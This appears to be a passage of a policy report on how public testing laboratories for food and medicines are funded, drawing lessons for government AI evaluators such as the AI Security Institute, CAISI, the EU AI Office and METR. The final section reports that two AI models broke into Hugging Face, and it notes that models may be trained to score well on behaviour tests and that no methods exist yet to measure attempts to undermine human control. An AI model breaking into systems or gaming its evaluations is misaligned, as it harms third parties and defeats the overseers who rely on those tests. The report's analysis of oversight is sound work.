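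The FDA's programme remains open to applications until January 2028. The FDA expects to make 75 awards of up to $1.5 million, according to its notice, *Laboratory Flexible Funding Model (LFFM)*, which still lists method development among the work the programme may fund. The money is discretionary, so no laboratory is guaranteed a grant. Applicants for product testing money must already have accreditation for at least one relevant method. A laboratory that let its accreditation lapse after losing a grant would therefore have to pay to regain it before applying again.

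### The 2026 cyclospora outbreak

In summer 2026 the American system faced its largest test since the cuts, an outbreak of illness caused by lettuce carrying the parasite cyclospora. By the end of August the CDC had confirmed more than 17,000 cases and two deaths, according to CT Mirror (2026). Since December 2024, staffing had fallen by 23 per cent at the FDA and 28 per cent at the CDC, where the team monitoring parasites had shrunk from 11 people to three.

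The outbreak does not show that cutting laboratory grants made food more dangerous. Jennifer McEntire, a food microbiologist, told the news service Stateline that the federal cuts had not necessarily made contamination more likely but may have affected the course of the outbreak, for example by slowing the response. Most of the criticism concerned tracking illness rather than testing food. In 2025 the CDC had stopped requiring states in one surveillance network to report cyclospora and five other causes of food poisoning.

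The health department denied that the staff cuts or the changes to surveillance had made outbreaks harder to detect, according to KFF Health News' *Cyclospora Boosts Fears That Worse Foodborne Outbreaks Are Ahead*. The department said FDA investigators had kept their jobs and the CDC had never stopped monitoring cyclospora. Czopek (2026) found in *Diarrhea parasites, glass in bread* that American data were too incomplete to show whether food was becoming less safe.

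The president's budget for 2027 proposes another $33 million for food safety. A House bill includes $118 million for state and local inspections, $2 million more than in 2026, according to the Congressional Western Caucus' *FY27 Agriculture, Rural Development, Food and Drug Administration, and Related Agencies*. More money for inspections would not by itself restore the laboratory grants.

### The plan to close FDA laboratories in 2007

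Congress has protected food laboratories before. In March 2007 the FDA announced a reorganisation that would close seven of its 13 field laboratories, which tested food and medicines. Its commissioner, Andrew von Eschenbach, told a House subcommittee that the reorganisation would help the agency prevent and respond to food safety problems. The Center for Effective Government's *Amidst Increased Scrutiny, FDA Wants to Shut Testing Labs* cites testimony that the six remaining laboratories would match or exceed the capacity of all 13.

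Two senior members of the House, John Dingell and Bart Stupak, opened an investigation. They were particularly worried about losing the FDA's only laboratory able to detect radioactive contamination in food. In a letter quoted by Consumerist, they said the FDA planned to cut 37 per cent of its field laboratory analysts, whose number had already fallen by 24 per cent since 2003. Together, the two reductions would have left fewer than half as many analysts as in 2003. New instruments might have made each analyst more productive, but output per analyst would have had to more than double to keep testing at its 2003 level.

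In July the House and Senate spending committees approved bills that would have prohibited the closures, according to Government Executive's *Appropriators put the brakes on FDA consolidation plan* (2007). The FDA first postponed the plan to hear from a presidential working group on import safety, according to CIDRAP News' *FDA reverses plan to close field labs* (2007). It cancelled the closures on 17 August, and the House Committee on Energy and Commerce credited pressure from Congress in *Dingell, Stupak Respond to FDA Decision to Halt Lab Closings* (2007). A second reorganisation plan in January 2008 left all the field laboratories open, according to Government Executive's *FDA reverses course, will not close field laboratories* (2008).

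Congress could intervene because a single federal agency, the FDA, had proposed all seven closures at once. British councils closed their laboratories separately, so Parliament never had a single plan to reject. But keeping the American laboratories open did not guarantee them enough staff. The 24 per cent fall in analysts had happened before the FDA proposed the closures.

### Short grants and core funding

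Core funding is regular money for a laboratory's general running costs. The Food Standards Agency told its board in 2022 that its support for the laboratories was "not core funding" and did not commit the agency to a long relationship with them. Whether funding is core affects what a laboratory can safely buy and whom it can hire.

After its budget cut, the laboratory in the earlier worked example can test 2,400 samples a year, at £50 each on top of its fixed costs. With another £125,000 a year in core funding, it could test 4,900, if councils had the officers to collect them. If it instead received a single grant of £125,000 for a new instrument that cost £15,000 a year to service, it could do a new kind of test, but its fixed costs would rise and it could afford only 2,100 samples a year. It would need new customers for the instrument, or another grant, to avoid testing fewer samples than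 before.

A short grant therefore works best for a one-off cost, such as developing a method or replacing an instrument that the laboratory already pays to maintain. Accreditation is less suitable because the laboratory has to keep paying for it.

Staff are even harder to fund this way. A public analyst usually takes about four years to qualify, but the British money from the 2021 spending review covered only the three years from 2022 to 2025. A laboratory that hired a trainee at the start could not know who would pay the salary in the final year. The American grants ran for five years, long enough to recruit and train scientists, but many posts still depended on renewal. About 65 per cent of the money in federal cooperative agreements for state food programmes pays for staff, according to an estimate in Agri-Pulse's *States prepare for steep cuts in food safety inspection funds*, so a state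 that loses such an agreement has little to cut except staff.

Short grants have advantages for the government, which can stop funding a project that fails and move money when a laboratory closes or a new risk appears. Guaranteed core funding could protect a badly run laboratory, or let a council reduce its own contribution by the same amount. Core funding is not always secure either, since a government can freeze it and let inflation reduce its value, as has happened to Food Standards Scotland.

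If the Food Standards Agency signed five-year contracts guaranteeing each laboratory a minimum number of retail samples to test, the laboratory could hire a chemist with more confidence, and the agency would receive test results for its money. At present the size of the survey can nearly double from one year to the next. Rare tests would need separate funding, because payment per sample brings in very little when hardly any samples arrive.

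## Medicines testing laboratories and how they are funded

Few figures follow the same laboratories for long enough to show whether medicines testing has declined as British food testing has. Europe's network of official medicines control laboratories has gained member countries since 2023, but laboratories within those countries may still have closed. Regulators can charge drug companies for some tests, and cuts to public budgets do not reduce that income. Tests on medicines already in pharmacies are less secure because no company has to buy these tests. The US FDA reported only about 50 such tests in 2024 and announced in November 2026 that it would do more.

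### Counting laboratories in Europe

The European Directorate for the Quality of Medicines & HealthCare (EDQM), part of the Council of Europe, coordinates the network. The Council is separate from the EU and includes the UK. In 2023 the network covered 34 European and seven non-European countries, according to EDQM. By July 2025 it had 69 laboratories in 43 countries, according to GMP Publishing's *EDQM*. The newcomers included Egypt, which had just joined as an associate member.

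EDQM (2025) also gives a lower figure of 61 laboratories from 41 countries, which counts only those at the annual meeting in Oslo in May 2025. The difference between 61 and 69 is probably due to absences rather than growth.

These counts do not establish a trend in either direction. The number of countries stays the same when a country closes one of its two laboratories, and neither number changes when a laboratory loses half its chemists. Staff and sample numbers over many years would be better evidence. Some national reports cover part of this, such as the Danish Medicines Agency's *Annual OMCL Report 2025*, which has sections on sampling, results and difficulties encountered. To find a European trend, someone would have to combine such reports country by country.

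### What company fees pay for

Regulators can require a public laboratory to check each batch of a vaccine or blood product before it goes on sale. Manufacturers cannot sell a batch without a certificate, so the regulator can charge them for the test. Most other medicines reach a public laboratory only if an official takes a sample from the market. No company requests these tests, so the regulator usually has to pay for them from its general budget. The EU also pays part of the cost of the European network.

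Batch fees protect a laboratory's income better than councils' fees do, because the customer cannot save money by cancelling the test. The laboratory in the earlier example lost £120,000 a year when councils' budgets fell by a fifth. If its customers had been vaccine companies that had to have every batch tested, the same cut would not have changed its income.

The laboratory would still lose money if companies made fewer batches or had them tested elsewhere. If it lost a quarter of its work, it would have 4,500 samples left to test. Each would contribute £100 towards fixed costs of £600,000, resulting in a loss of £150,000.

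A yearly charge on every licensed product or factory is more flexible, because the money arrives whether or not the laboratory tests anything, so it could pay for testing samples from pharmacies. The charge need not be large. The FDA's inventory listed 5,953 sites making medicines for the American market at the end of September 2025, according to the agency's *Report on the State of Pharmaceutical Quality*. Rent on the FDA's main drug-testing laboratory is about $2.5 million a year, or roughly $413 per site. Scientists and instruments would add to the cost. But a yearly charge protects the regulator's income, not necessarily the laboratory's, because managers may prefer to spend the money on approving new products or inspecting factories.

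### The objection to industry fees

A regulator funded by company fees may hesitate to upset those companies. Companies can also influence what the fees pay for. RAPS's *GDUFA IV* reports that the FDA negotiated with industry for months before publishing its proposed commitments for the next round of generic drug fees. A company with an application waiting wants a quick decision, but has little reason to ask for more tests on products it already sells. Fees could therefore lead a regulator to give testing lower priority, even if no one interferes with the results.

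A more direct risk is that manufacturers might favour a lenient laboratory if they can choose, much as councils choose a cheap one.

The usual safeguards deal mainly with pressure on individual results. The government sets the fee, the company pays the same amount whether the batch passes or fails, and the scientists are not allowed to have a financial interest in the companies whose products they test. Common rules and proficiency tests can expose a laboratory whose results differ from those of other laboratories. American law also prevents the FDA from collecting generic drug fees unless Congress provides a minimum amount of general funding, so fees cannot simply replace taxes.

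None of these funding arrangements guarantees that a regulator will test enough. A government could reserve part of the fee income for samples that the regulator chooses, but companies would be paying for tests that might lead to recalls of their own products. The Dutch food institute avoids this conflict of interest by refusing work from companies, but that makes it more dependent on the government.

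### Sharing tests between countries

EU countries share the work of checking vaccine and blood product batches. A member state may require a public laboratory to test each batch, but it must accept the result if another member state's laboratory has already tested it. The laboratory tests samples, reviews the manufacturer's records and issues a certificate. A presentation by EDQM (2025) describes the principle as one batch, one test and one certificate.

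Countries can save a lot by sharing tests. Suppose it costs €200,000 a year to keep a vaccine test ready and another €1,000 to test each batch, and ten countries receive doses from the same 50 batches a year. If each country tested every batch itself, each would spend €250,000, or €2.5 million between them. One laboratory could test the batches for all ten for €250,000, or €25,000 per country. A small country could then have every batch checked without owning the equipment, and perhaps specialise in a different test that the others need.

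If one of the ten countries left and had to test the batches itself, its cost would rise tenfold to €250,000. The other nine would pay about €27,800 each instead of €25,000. The departing country could avoid most of the expense by continuing to accept the others' certificates, but they would not have to accept its certificates.

The UK is in a similar position after Brexit. The Danish Medicines Agency's *European laboratory cooperation* describes two levels of membership. Every country in the European Pharmacopoeia convention, a treaty on common standards for medicines, can take part in quality assurance and proficiency testing. Batch release and the coordinated testing of medicines on the market are limited to countries in the EU and the European Economic Area. The UK remains in the wider network. *赴挪威參加「歐洲總體官方藥品管制實驗室(OMCL)年會暨歐盟生物藥品批次放行(OCABR)網絡年會」* (2025), by 鄧 and 侯, two officials from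 Taiwan's medicines regulator, lists it among the 43 member countries.

British chemists can still compare their results with those of laboratories abroad, but EU countries no longer have to recognise British batch certificates. A company that sells the same vaccine in Britain and the EU needs a certificate from an EU laboratory for any member state that requires one, so it has less reason to pay a British laboratory to test the vaccine.

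Laboratories outside these networks can negotiate some access. Taiwan's laboratory for biological medicines became an associate member of the wider network in 2018 and signed an agreement with the batch release network in 2019, which allowed it to attend meetings. Countries outside the EU also use the EU's certificates when deciding whether to accept a batch.

### The UK regulator's laboratories

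Leaving the shared system gave the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) more responsibility at home. The chair's foreword to the MHRA's *Annual Report and Accounts 2021/22* (2022) describes the agency's transformation into a "sovereign regulator" and its work approving and releasing batches of Covid-19 vaccines for the UK market.

The regulator appears to be keeping up with this compulsory work. It aims to certify 95 per cent of vaccine batches within 43 days and of blood product batches within 15. According to MHRA performance data, it certified 100 per cent within these times in September 2026 and in the financial year so far.

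How quickly a laboratory tests batches is a poor guide to its size, because if companies sent half as many batches after Brexit, half the staff could meet the same deadlines. The targets also leave out ordinary tablets that officials sample from the market. A regulator short of money could cut this testing with fewer complaints than it would get for delaying vaccine certificates, since patients will not notice that a tablet went untested. The evidence on staffing and sample numbers is too thin to say whether the MHRA has made such cuts, or whether its laboratories have lost chemists as the public analysts' laboratories have.

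### How little the FDA tests

Better data are available for the United States, and they show little testing. A 2025 investigation by the non-profit newsroom ProPublica found that the FDA had reported fewer than 650 tests under its drug quality surveillance programme since 2018, about 94 per cent of them with passing results. In 2024, the latest year with data, the FDA reported just over 50 tests.

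The average for 2018 to 2023 was therefore no more than about 100 a year, and the 2024 figure was roughly half that. One low year does not prove a decline, especially since the total leaves out hand sanitisers, supplements, studies that the FDA commissions and any tests it does not publish. The FDA should be able to show whether testing has declined, because its instructions call for a yearly summary of how many samples of each medicine it collected and tested.

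The FDA tests only a small share of generic drugs. Its catalogue lists 14,753 approved applications for generics, and testing each once at the 2024 rate would take more than 250 years. From 2018 to 2024 the FDA reported two tests of metoprolol, a heart medicine that about 15 million Americans take, and seven of the antidepressant bupropion. It took all its samples of each drug from a single manufacturer, although dozens of companies had approval to sell the two drugs.

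Janet Woodcock, who led the FDA's drug safety work for many years, told ProPublica that the agency did not have the resources to test more. She also thought random testing was the wrong way to maintain quality, and preferred training and better manufacturing. There is a good case for this, because a well-run factory protects every batch and testing a few tablets reveals little about the millions of others.

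Albinus D'Sa, a retired FDA chemist and former deputy director of the agency's India office, favoured regular testing because an inspection covers manufacturing only at one point in time. Companies' own test results may also be false. In 2023 the FDA barred two Indian factories belonging to Intas Pharmaceuticals from exporting to the US, partly because workers had manipulated test records to hide bad results. Inspectors discovered this, so the case supports inspections as well as independent testing.

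The EU puts more of the cost on manufacturers. Companies that ship medicines to the EU from India or China must have every batch tested in an EU laboratory, according to ProPublica. The US has no such requirement.

### The FDA's laboratory and staff in 2025

In early March 2025 the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting body, listed the lease on the FDA's St. Louis laboratory for cancellation. About 70 people worked there, mostly scientists, according to St. Louis Public Radio (2025). Howard Sklamberg, a former FDA deputy commissioner, called it the FDA's most important pharmaceutical laboratory and said it did most of the testing for the drug centre, the part of the FDA that regulates most medicines.

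Al-Faruque (2025) reported in *FDA's St. Louis drug testing lab to remain open despite DOGE claim* that, within days, officials said the laboratory would stay open. Nobody explained the reversal. The cost-cutters had claimed a total saving of $19.2 million, about eight years' rent. That figure covers the building, but any laboratory that took over the work would also have needed space for the scientists and instruments.

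The FDA kept the laboratory but lost many staff. Its drug centre had 1,093 fewer employees by the end of the 2025 financial year, after gaining 259 the year before (Eglovitch, 2025, *FDA’s drug and biologics centers report steep drop in headcount*). The figure covers the whole centre, so it does not show how many laboratory scientists left.

Factory inspections rose from 972 to 1,248 that year even though the headcount fell, with almost all of the increase in the US. The FDA had just begun to count plants that make medical gases such as oxygen in its quality report, which may explain part of the rise.

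The FDA also completed two targeted studies of non-prescription medicines. In one, it tested more than 160 cough, cold and allergy products for diethylene glycol and ethylene glycol, toxic solvents that have killed children in several countries. None exceeded the safety limit of 0.1 per cent. If 1 per cent of such products had been over the limit, a random sample of 160 would have had an 80 per cent chance of including at least one. The result therefore suggests that contamination is not common, but it does not rule out a single bad batch.

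The other study measured benzene, which can cause cancer, in 189 aerosol products such as sunscreens and antiperspirants. The highest reading was 1 part per million, half the usual limit.

Together the studies covered about 350 products, many more than the 50 or so tests reported for 2024. But each tested for one kind of contamination and would not have detected a tablet with too little active drug. The FDA paid for both through outside contracts, which let it expand testing without hiring permanent staff, though it could lose the capacity when a contract ends.

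### The promise of more testing in 2026

In November 2026 the FDA announced a programme, Enhanced Approach for Sampling and Testing, to test medicines more often and buy them from pharmacies and wholesalers. The FDA did not specify how many it would test, according to Roy (2026), in *FDA to Expand Prescription Drug Testing After ProPublica Revealed Safety Concerns*. A spokesperson did not answer questions about how it would choose them, or what would happen to manufacturers of poor products apart from the FDA posting the results online.

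Pharmacists were also waiting for details. In *Unanswered questions on FDA sampling program* (2026), the National Community Pharmacists Association asked how the FDA would set the price and how much notice it would give. The association did not yet know whether the programme covered prescription medicines, although Roy reported that it did. Going from 50 tests a year to 100 would only restore the earlier average, so the programme's value depends heavily on the number of tests, which the FDA has not given.

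### Problems that outsiders found first

In at least one case the FDA confirmed a fault years after outsiders had reported it. Joe Graedon, a pharmacologist who runs a consumer website, arranged for independent tests of one of Teva's generic versions of bupropion. The pills released the drug faster than the branded version, and patients had described headaches, anxiety and suicidal thoughts. Graedon urged the FDA to investigate in 2007 and sent it dozens of pill bottles. In 2012, after sponsoring its own study, the FDA announced that the product was not equivalent to the brand. Teva withdrew it but said it posed no safety concerns.

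ProPublica commissioned Valisure, a private laboratory in Connecticut, to test 11 samples of three common medicines. Most passed, but one version of bupropion, from Intas, and one of metoprolol, from Teva, dissolved more slowly than the branded drugs, which experts said could make them less effective. The Intas product had passed the only test the FDA had reported since barring the factory's other exports. Intas said its bupropion was safe and equivalent to the brand, and that it no longer made the drug for the US. Eleven samples are too few to estimate how common such problems are.

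The US Defense Department is using Valisure for a much larger project, covering about 2,000 versions of more than 40 essential drugs. In early results, 10 to 15 per cent fell into a "high risk" group. That is about twice the 6 per cent failure rate in the FDA's programme, but the two figures are not directly comparable, because a drug can be placed in the Defense Department's group for dissolving differently from better versions, even if it meets the legal standard.

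FDA officials opposed the project at a 2023 meeting. They questioned the test methods and the choice of laboratory, and cited a 2020 study in which the FDA tested more than 250 difficult-to-make drugs and found no problems. *GDP in the US*, a trade article about an FDA warning, reports that FDA inspectors have also criticised Valisure's contract testing, including its analytical methods. The criticism matters because how fast a tablet dissolves depends partly on how the laboratory runs the test.

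One official at the meeting also warned that the Defense Department's concerns could "undermine confidence in the drug supply". This points to a conflict that public funding would not remove, because a medicines regulator, unlike a council testing a butcher's mince, is testing products it approved itself. A bad result may therefore embarrass the regulator as well as the manufacturer. Douglas Throckmorton, a former FDA official, saw the system's record more favourably. He took Sun Pharma's repeated recalls of its bupropion, which did not dissolve correctly, as a sign that manufacturers were monitoring their products.

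Simple screening can be cheap. At the University of Kentucky's hospital, Robert Lodder's team uses light to record a chemical fingerprint of incoming injectable drugs and looks for batches that differ from the rest. Since 2020 the team has screened hundreds of thousands of samples of about 350 medicines, at a cost of less than 0.01 per cent of the pharmacy's drug budget. About a tenth of the medicines failed the first check. Lodder cleared some after a second look and reported 20 to the FDA. The method produces false alarms, but it could help a better-equipped laboratory decide what to test.

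### Long-standing shortages in India

India's cough syrup poisonings in 2025 exposed a shortage of public checks rather than a decline in them. At least 23 children died in Madhya Pradesh after taking Coldrif, a syrup made in Tamil Nadu, according to Aditi (2025), in *CAG Report Reveals Tamil Nadu Drug Testing Lapses As 23 Children Die*. ThePrint reported that diethylene glycol made up as much as 48.6 per cent of the syrup, nearly 500 times the permitted level. At that level, a single test for diethylene glycol on an affected bottle would have detected the contamination.

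Manufacturers were supposed to do such tests. After the deaths, India's drug regulator said inspections had found that many companies did not test every batch of their ingredients and finished medicines (Muzaffar, 2025, *India’s top drug regulator admits widespread lapses after 20 children die*).

NDTV's *Amid Cough Syrup Deaths, Big Reveal In Centre's 2024 Audit* reports that in 2024 India's national auditor found a shortfall in Tamil Nadu's drug tests, as well as years of missed inspections, too little sampling and a lack of staff. Health Policy Watch's *Toxic Cough Syrup, Weak Oversight* adds that the central drug laboratory in Hyderabad does not test locally distributed medicines.

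Testing was also slow after children began to die. Officials sent samples to a laboratory in Bhopal on 30 September, but staff there were busy with other medicines and then went on leave for a festival, according to media reports that ThePrint cited. Tamil Nadu began an emergency inspection on 1 October and declared the syrup adulterated within days.

More laboratories would not necessarily have helped. Tamil Nadu had ten vacant posts for drug inspectors, the officials who collect samples, according to The Federal's *Contaminated cough syrup tragedy exposes India's chronic drug regulation crisis*. Uttarakhand said it could test 750 samples a year, but it tested only 226 between April 2015 and January 2019, about 8 per cent of its capacity for that period. English councils also left free hygiene tests unused because they had too few officers to collect food samples.

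## What the record implies for public bodies that test AI systems

Governments have begun to test AI systems independently of the companies that develop them. They pay their testers directly, so the testers do not lose income when orders for tests fall, as public analysts' laboratories did. But developers control much of what the testers can examine and compete with them for staff, and some of the testers' budgets last only a year.

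### Three public bodies

The UK's AI Security Institute describes itself as a research organisation within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). It studies the risks of advanced AI and tests powerful models, some before release. DSIT reported in its 2025/26 accounts that the institute had more than 100 technical staff, had tested more than 30 models and had access agreements with the major developers. The institute also publishes Inspect, open-source software that other evaluators can use to run tests.

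The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency. In a budget presentation, NIST (2026) planned for CAISI to lead American testing of commercial AI systems, including tests for cybersecurity and for chemical and biological threats. CAISI would also analyse the most advanced Chinese models.

The EU AI Office enforces the EU's rules on general-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots. According to 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, the office has been able since 2 August 2026 to demand documents, require access to models, evaluate them, order companies to fix problems and impose fines. It can also have a model taken off the market. Neither the British nor the American body appears to have a comparable power to require access to a model.

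| Body | Latest figures for money or staff | Access to unreleased models |
|---|---|---|
| AI Security Institute | Extra £120 million announced in October 2026; over 100 technical staff | Agreements with developers |
| CAISI | $11.0 million now; $28.0 million requested for 2027 | Apparently voluntary |
| EU AI Office | 36 staff in its evaluation unit | Legal power since August 2026 |

HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) gives the £120 million figure but does not state how many years the money covers. Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* puts it at about $161 million. Spread over three years, it would add about $54 million a year to what the institute already receives. That addition would be nearly five times CAISI's present budget and about 19 times the £2.1 million a year that the Food Standards Agency obtained for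 its laboratory work from 2022 to 2025.

Estimates of CAISI's budget vary slightly. IFP, a think tank, put CAISI's operational budget at $15 million and argued that this was too little for the tasks the Trump administration had given it. The White House's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told Congress in January 2026 that CAISI could "certainly benefit from more resources", FedScoop reported.

The same British announcement gives some indication of the developers' scale. OpenAI and Anthropic promised a separate public body, the new AI Biosecurity Lab, up to £200 million in credits for using their models. That maximum is more than the government is adding to the AI Security Institute's budget. The comparison is rough, because the credits probably cost the companies less than their face value and don't include what the companies spend on research or on testing their own models.

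### Access to the models

People who write about AI testing often compare it with finance. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, likened evaluators working inside AI companies to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place in banks. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes and rejects this comparison, and instead judges evaluators by the independence rules for accountants. Neither writer draws the parallels with food testing, which this report infers from the two records.

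If a developer stopped cooperating with the AI Security Institute, the institute would keep its budget but could lose access to that company's unreleased models. It could still test whatever the company sold to the public, just as an officer can buy mince from a butcher. The mince on sale is the product that matters, but some dangers from AI may arise before a model goes on sale.

*Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), by the AI testing organization Apollo Research, argues that some of the worst risks come from models that a developer is still using only internally, so tests of the final version arrive too late. It cites an incident in which two OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, which OpenAI confirmed in July 2026. According to Apollo, the problem arose much earlier in development than the stage outsiders usually test. Apollo would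 gain if companies accepted this argument, because it wants to place its own evaluators inside them, but the incident supports its point about timing.

The EU has the strongest legal powers to deal with a developer that refuses access. But before the AI Office's enforcement powers took effect, the EU learned of the Hugging Face break-in from a company's blog post, as Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, complained. The office sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after those powers took effect, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

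Reading a company's documents takes fewer specialists than testing its models, and the office has few. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported that its evaluation unit has 36 people. Eight think tanks have asked the European Commission to raise the number to 160 by 2030, according to *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (AI Founders, 2026), which expects enforcement to be driven by complaints until then. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) also described criticism of the pace and resourcing of enforcement. The British record gives some reason for concern, because councils took fewer and fewer food samples even though they kept their legal power to take them.

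### Which tests could disappear

An AI institute with a central budget can keep a test without the steady flow of orders that a public analysts' laboratory needs, and there is little sign so far that AI testers are giving up methods for lack of demand. Such an institute could still lose a kind of testing if the government that funds it loses interest in that testing.

NIST's plans for CAISI in 2027 list cybersecurity, chemical and biological threats, Chinese models and the general state of AI progress. They do not list loss of control, the risk that people cannot stop an AI system from acting against their wishes. The omission is noticeable because the EU AI Office pays for outside help with loss of control and Amodei wants government testing to cover it. However, the list is not exhaustive, so CAISI may test for it anyway.

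An earlier presentation by NIST (2026) lists five focus areas for CAISI, two of which concern the adoption of American AI at home and abroad. CAISI therefore also promotes an industry whose products it tests, so a bad result could embarrass it, just as a bad result can embarrass a medicines regulator.

A larger difficulty is that some of the tests have no settled method. A public analyst looking for beef in lamb mince has an accredited method and a legal definition of lamb. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, wrote that no such methods exist for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to undermine human control. Developers report their models' scores on standard tests of behaviour, but training may simply have taught the models to do well on those tests. Cotra, who works on outside investigations of AI companies, thinks it is too early to talk of "verifying"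 companies' safety claims, since most are too vague to prove or disprove, and that evaluators should first produce much more evidence.

Just before the horsemeat scandal, British laboratories tested plenty of meat but none of it for horse, so more of the same tests would have done little to reveal the problem. Similarly, more money for existing AI tests would do little to reveal a danger that none of them measures. A funder would need to pay for research as well as routine testing.

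### Competition for staff

The evidence that industry competes for specialists is more direct for AI than for food. Candidates who decided against becoming public analysts complained of too few posts and did not mention pay. Elizabeth Barnes, who heads the non-profit AI evaluator METR, wrote that METR has to hire people who might otherwise work for the leading developers, and pay them accordingly. METR needs them because the developers' safety arguments increasingly depend on details of how they train their models.

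Barnes was describing a charity, which can set its own salaries. A government institute may have less freedom to match a company's offer, although the AI Security Institute has still grown to more than 100 technical staff. AI testers have an advantage over food laboratories because no law reserves their work for holders of a single qualification, so an institute can replace a researcher who leaves with anyone suitable from a university or a company.

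Recruiting from such a small field makes independence harder, though. Gyges quotes METR's admission that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit. A strict rule against such ties would protect the results but exclude many of the people able to produce them. The law can be strict in food testing because chemists can learn to analyse meat without working in the meat trade.

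### Yearly budgets

Congress decides CAISI's funding every year. In June 2026 it was still working on the 2027 budget while officials prepared the request for 2028. Tech Jack Solutions, a trade site, noted that CAISI has no guaranteed budget. A researcher who joined because of the $28 million request could not know whether Congress would approve it or whether the funding would continue the following year.

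The budget request would more than double CAISI's funding while cutting the budget of its parent body, NIST. Funding for NIST's laboratory programmes, which include CAISI, would fall from $843.9 million to $729.2 million, and the House of Representatives proposed slightly less, $725.4 million. If CAISI received the full increase requested, funding for the rest of those programmes would fall by about 16 per cent. CAISI looks well protected for now because the administration has made AI a priority, but that could change, and other NIST scientists would then have a strong claim on the money.

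A bipartisan draft bill of June 2026, the Great American AI Act, would authorise $100 million a year for CAISI from 2027 to 2029, about nine times its present budget. An authorisation only permits spending, so Congress would still have to provide the money each year. The draft would also override state laws, and Tech Jack Solutions expected opposition to that provision to threaten the whole bill.

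Even if Congress provided the money, it would cover three years, which is no longer than British food laboratories got, and CAISI would still not know who would pay to maintain its tests afterwards.

### Private evaluators

Private organisations such as METR do some of the most detailed testing. METR says it has not accepted money from AI companies and cannot take donations from the leading companies' employees. Foundations and individual donors pay for much of its work. The AI Security Institute also supports it, and a small part of its income comes from a contract to advise the EU AI Office on loss of control. METR does use many free tokens, the units of text by which developers normally charge for their models. If a developer withdrew them, METR would keep its income, but its testing would cost more.

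Philanthropy can exceed public funding. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress and builds tests, lists in *Our funding* a $22.7 million grant from the foundation Coefficient Giving in October 2026. That is about twice CAISI's yearly budget, though the grant may cover more than one year. A group that depends on one large donor has the same problem as a laboratory that depends on one large council, even if the donor is generous now.

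Independence also has fixed costs, because an evaluator that holds developers' secrets has to pay for security however many assessments it carries out. In 2026 thieves stole one of METR's access keys for public AI models and ran up a large bill. Two months later, attackers probed its systems and tried to reach internal data. METR (2026) believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but it increased its spending on security.

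An evaluator funded by foundations still needs access, which only the developer can grant. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR staff access to its internal systems similar to what its own employees have. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators should hold no shares in the company they assess and should not depend on it. Yet the METR staff use equipment and office space that Anthropic provides, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Gyges had objected a month earlier that Anthropic could withdraw METR's access at any time.

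The right to publish has changed too. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed one of Anthropic's safety documents for METR. The company could have vetoed the review or removed any part of it, but did neither. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reported that Anthropic has no veto under the new arrangement, though it can still remove confidential information.

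METR's staff examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) reports that Anthropic used its right to make cuts to remove most of the evidence the staff had found most informative. Anthropic explained that the details could help other developers move faster. METR could disclose that the company had made cuts and whether METR's conclusions depended on the removed material.

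METR could also disagree with Anthropic in public. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold. A tester under the company's control would have been less likely to publish that.

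Readers still cannot check the reasoning because most of the best evidence is missing, so they have to trust METR's judgement. Cotra argues that evaluators should publish as much evidence as they can, partly because this makes it harder for companies to choose overly friendly evaluators. AI testing has no obvious equivalent of the Government Chemist that members of the public could turn to if they doubted a favourable result.

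### Required testing and who would pay

AI developers that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in 2026 pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators, but under a pledge each company can still choose its tester and the terms.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed replacing such voluntary steps with legislation. The November essay sets out five principles:

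- Companies would assess the risks whenever they began training a new frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, or using it internally.
- Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test the models, and the government could block a release or a training run.
- Evaluators would work inside every frontier company with access much like an employee's.
- A speed limit would stop AI systems from improving themselves without human involvement.
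- The law would moderate the pace of AI progress across the industry.

Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reported that Amodei wants the rules to be compulsory mainly because a single company that defected could endanger the public even if all the others behaved safely. The second principle resembles the way the Food Standards Agency designates official laboratories, some of them private. It would give testers a legal right of access to the models, which most testers now lack.

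Stanton's account mentions no fee or levy to pay for the tests. If AI companies hired and paid licensed testers themselves, they might choose the cheapest or most lenient, as drug companies might. A regulator could prevent this by collecting the money and assigning the tester.

A fee for each model would also give testers a financial reason to oppose Amodei's speed limit, which would mean fewer new models. If testers charged $1 million per model and the limit reduced the number of new models from 20 a year to 12, their yearly income would fall from $20 million to $12 million. A yearly charge on each developer would avoid this problem, and the regulator could spend it on tests that no company would choose to buy.

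The charge could be small. A rate of 0.01 per cent of revenue, which EY proposed for food businesses, would raise the $28 million requested for CAISI if AI developers had combined revenue of $280 billion. At 0.1 per cent, combined revenue of $28 billion would be enough. The law would also need a safeguard, like the one for generic drug fees, to discourage Congress from using the charge as a reason to cut CAISI's public funding.

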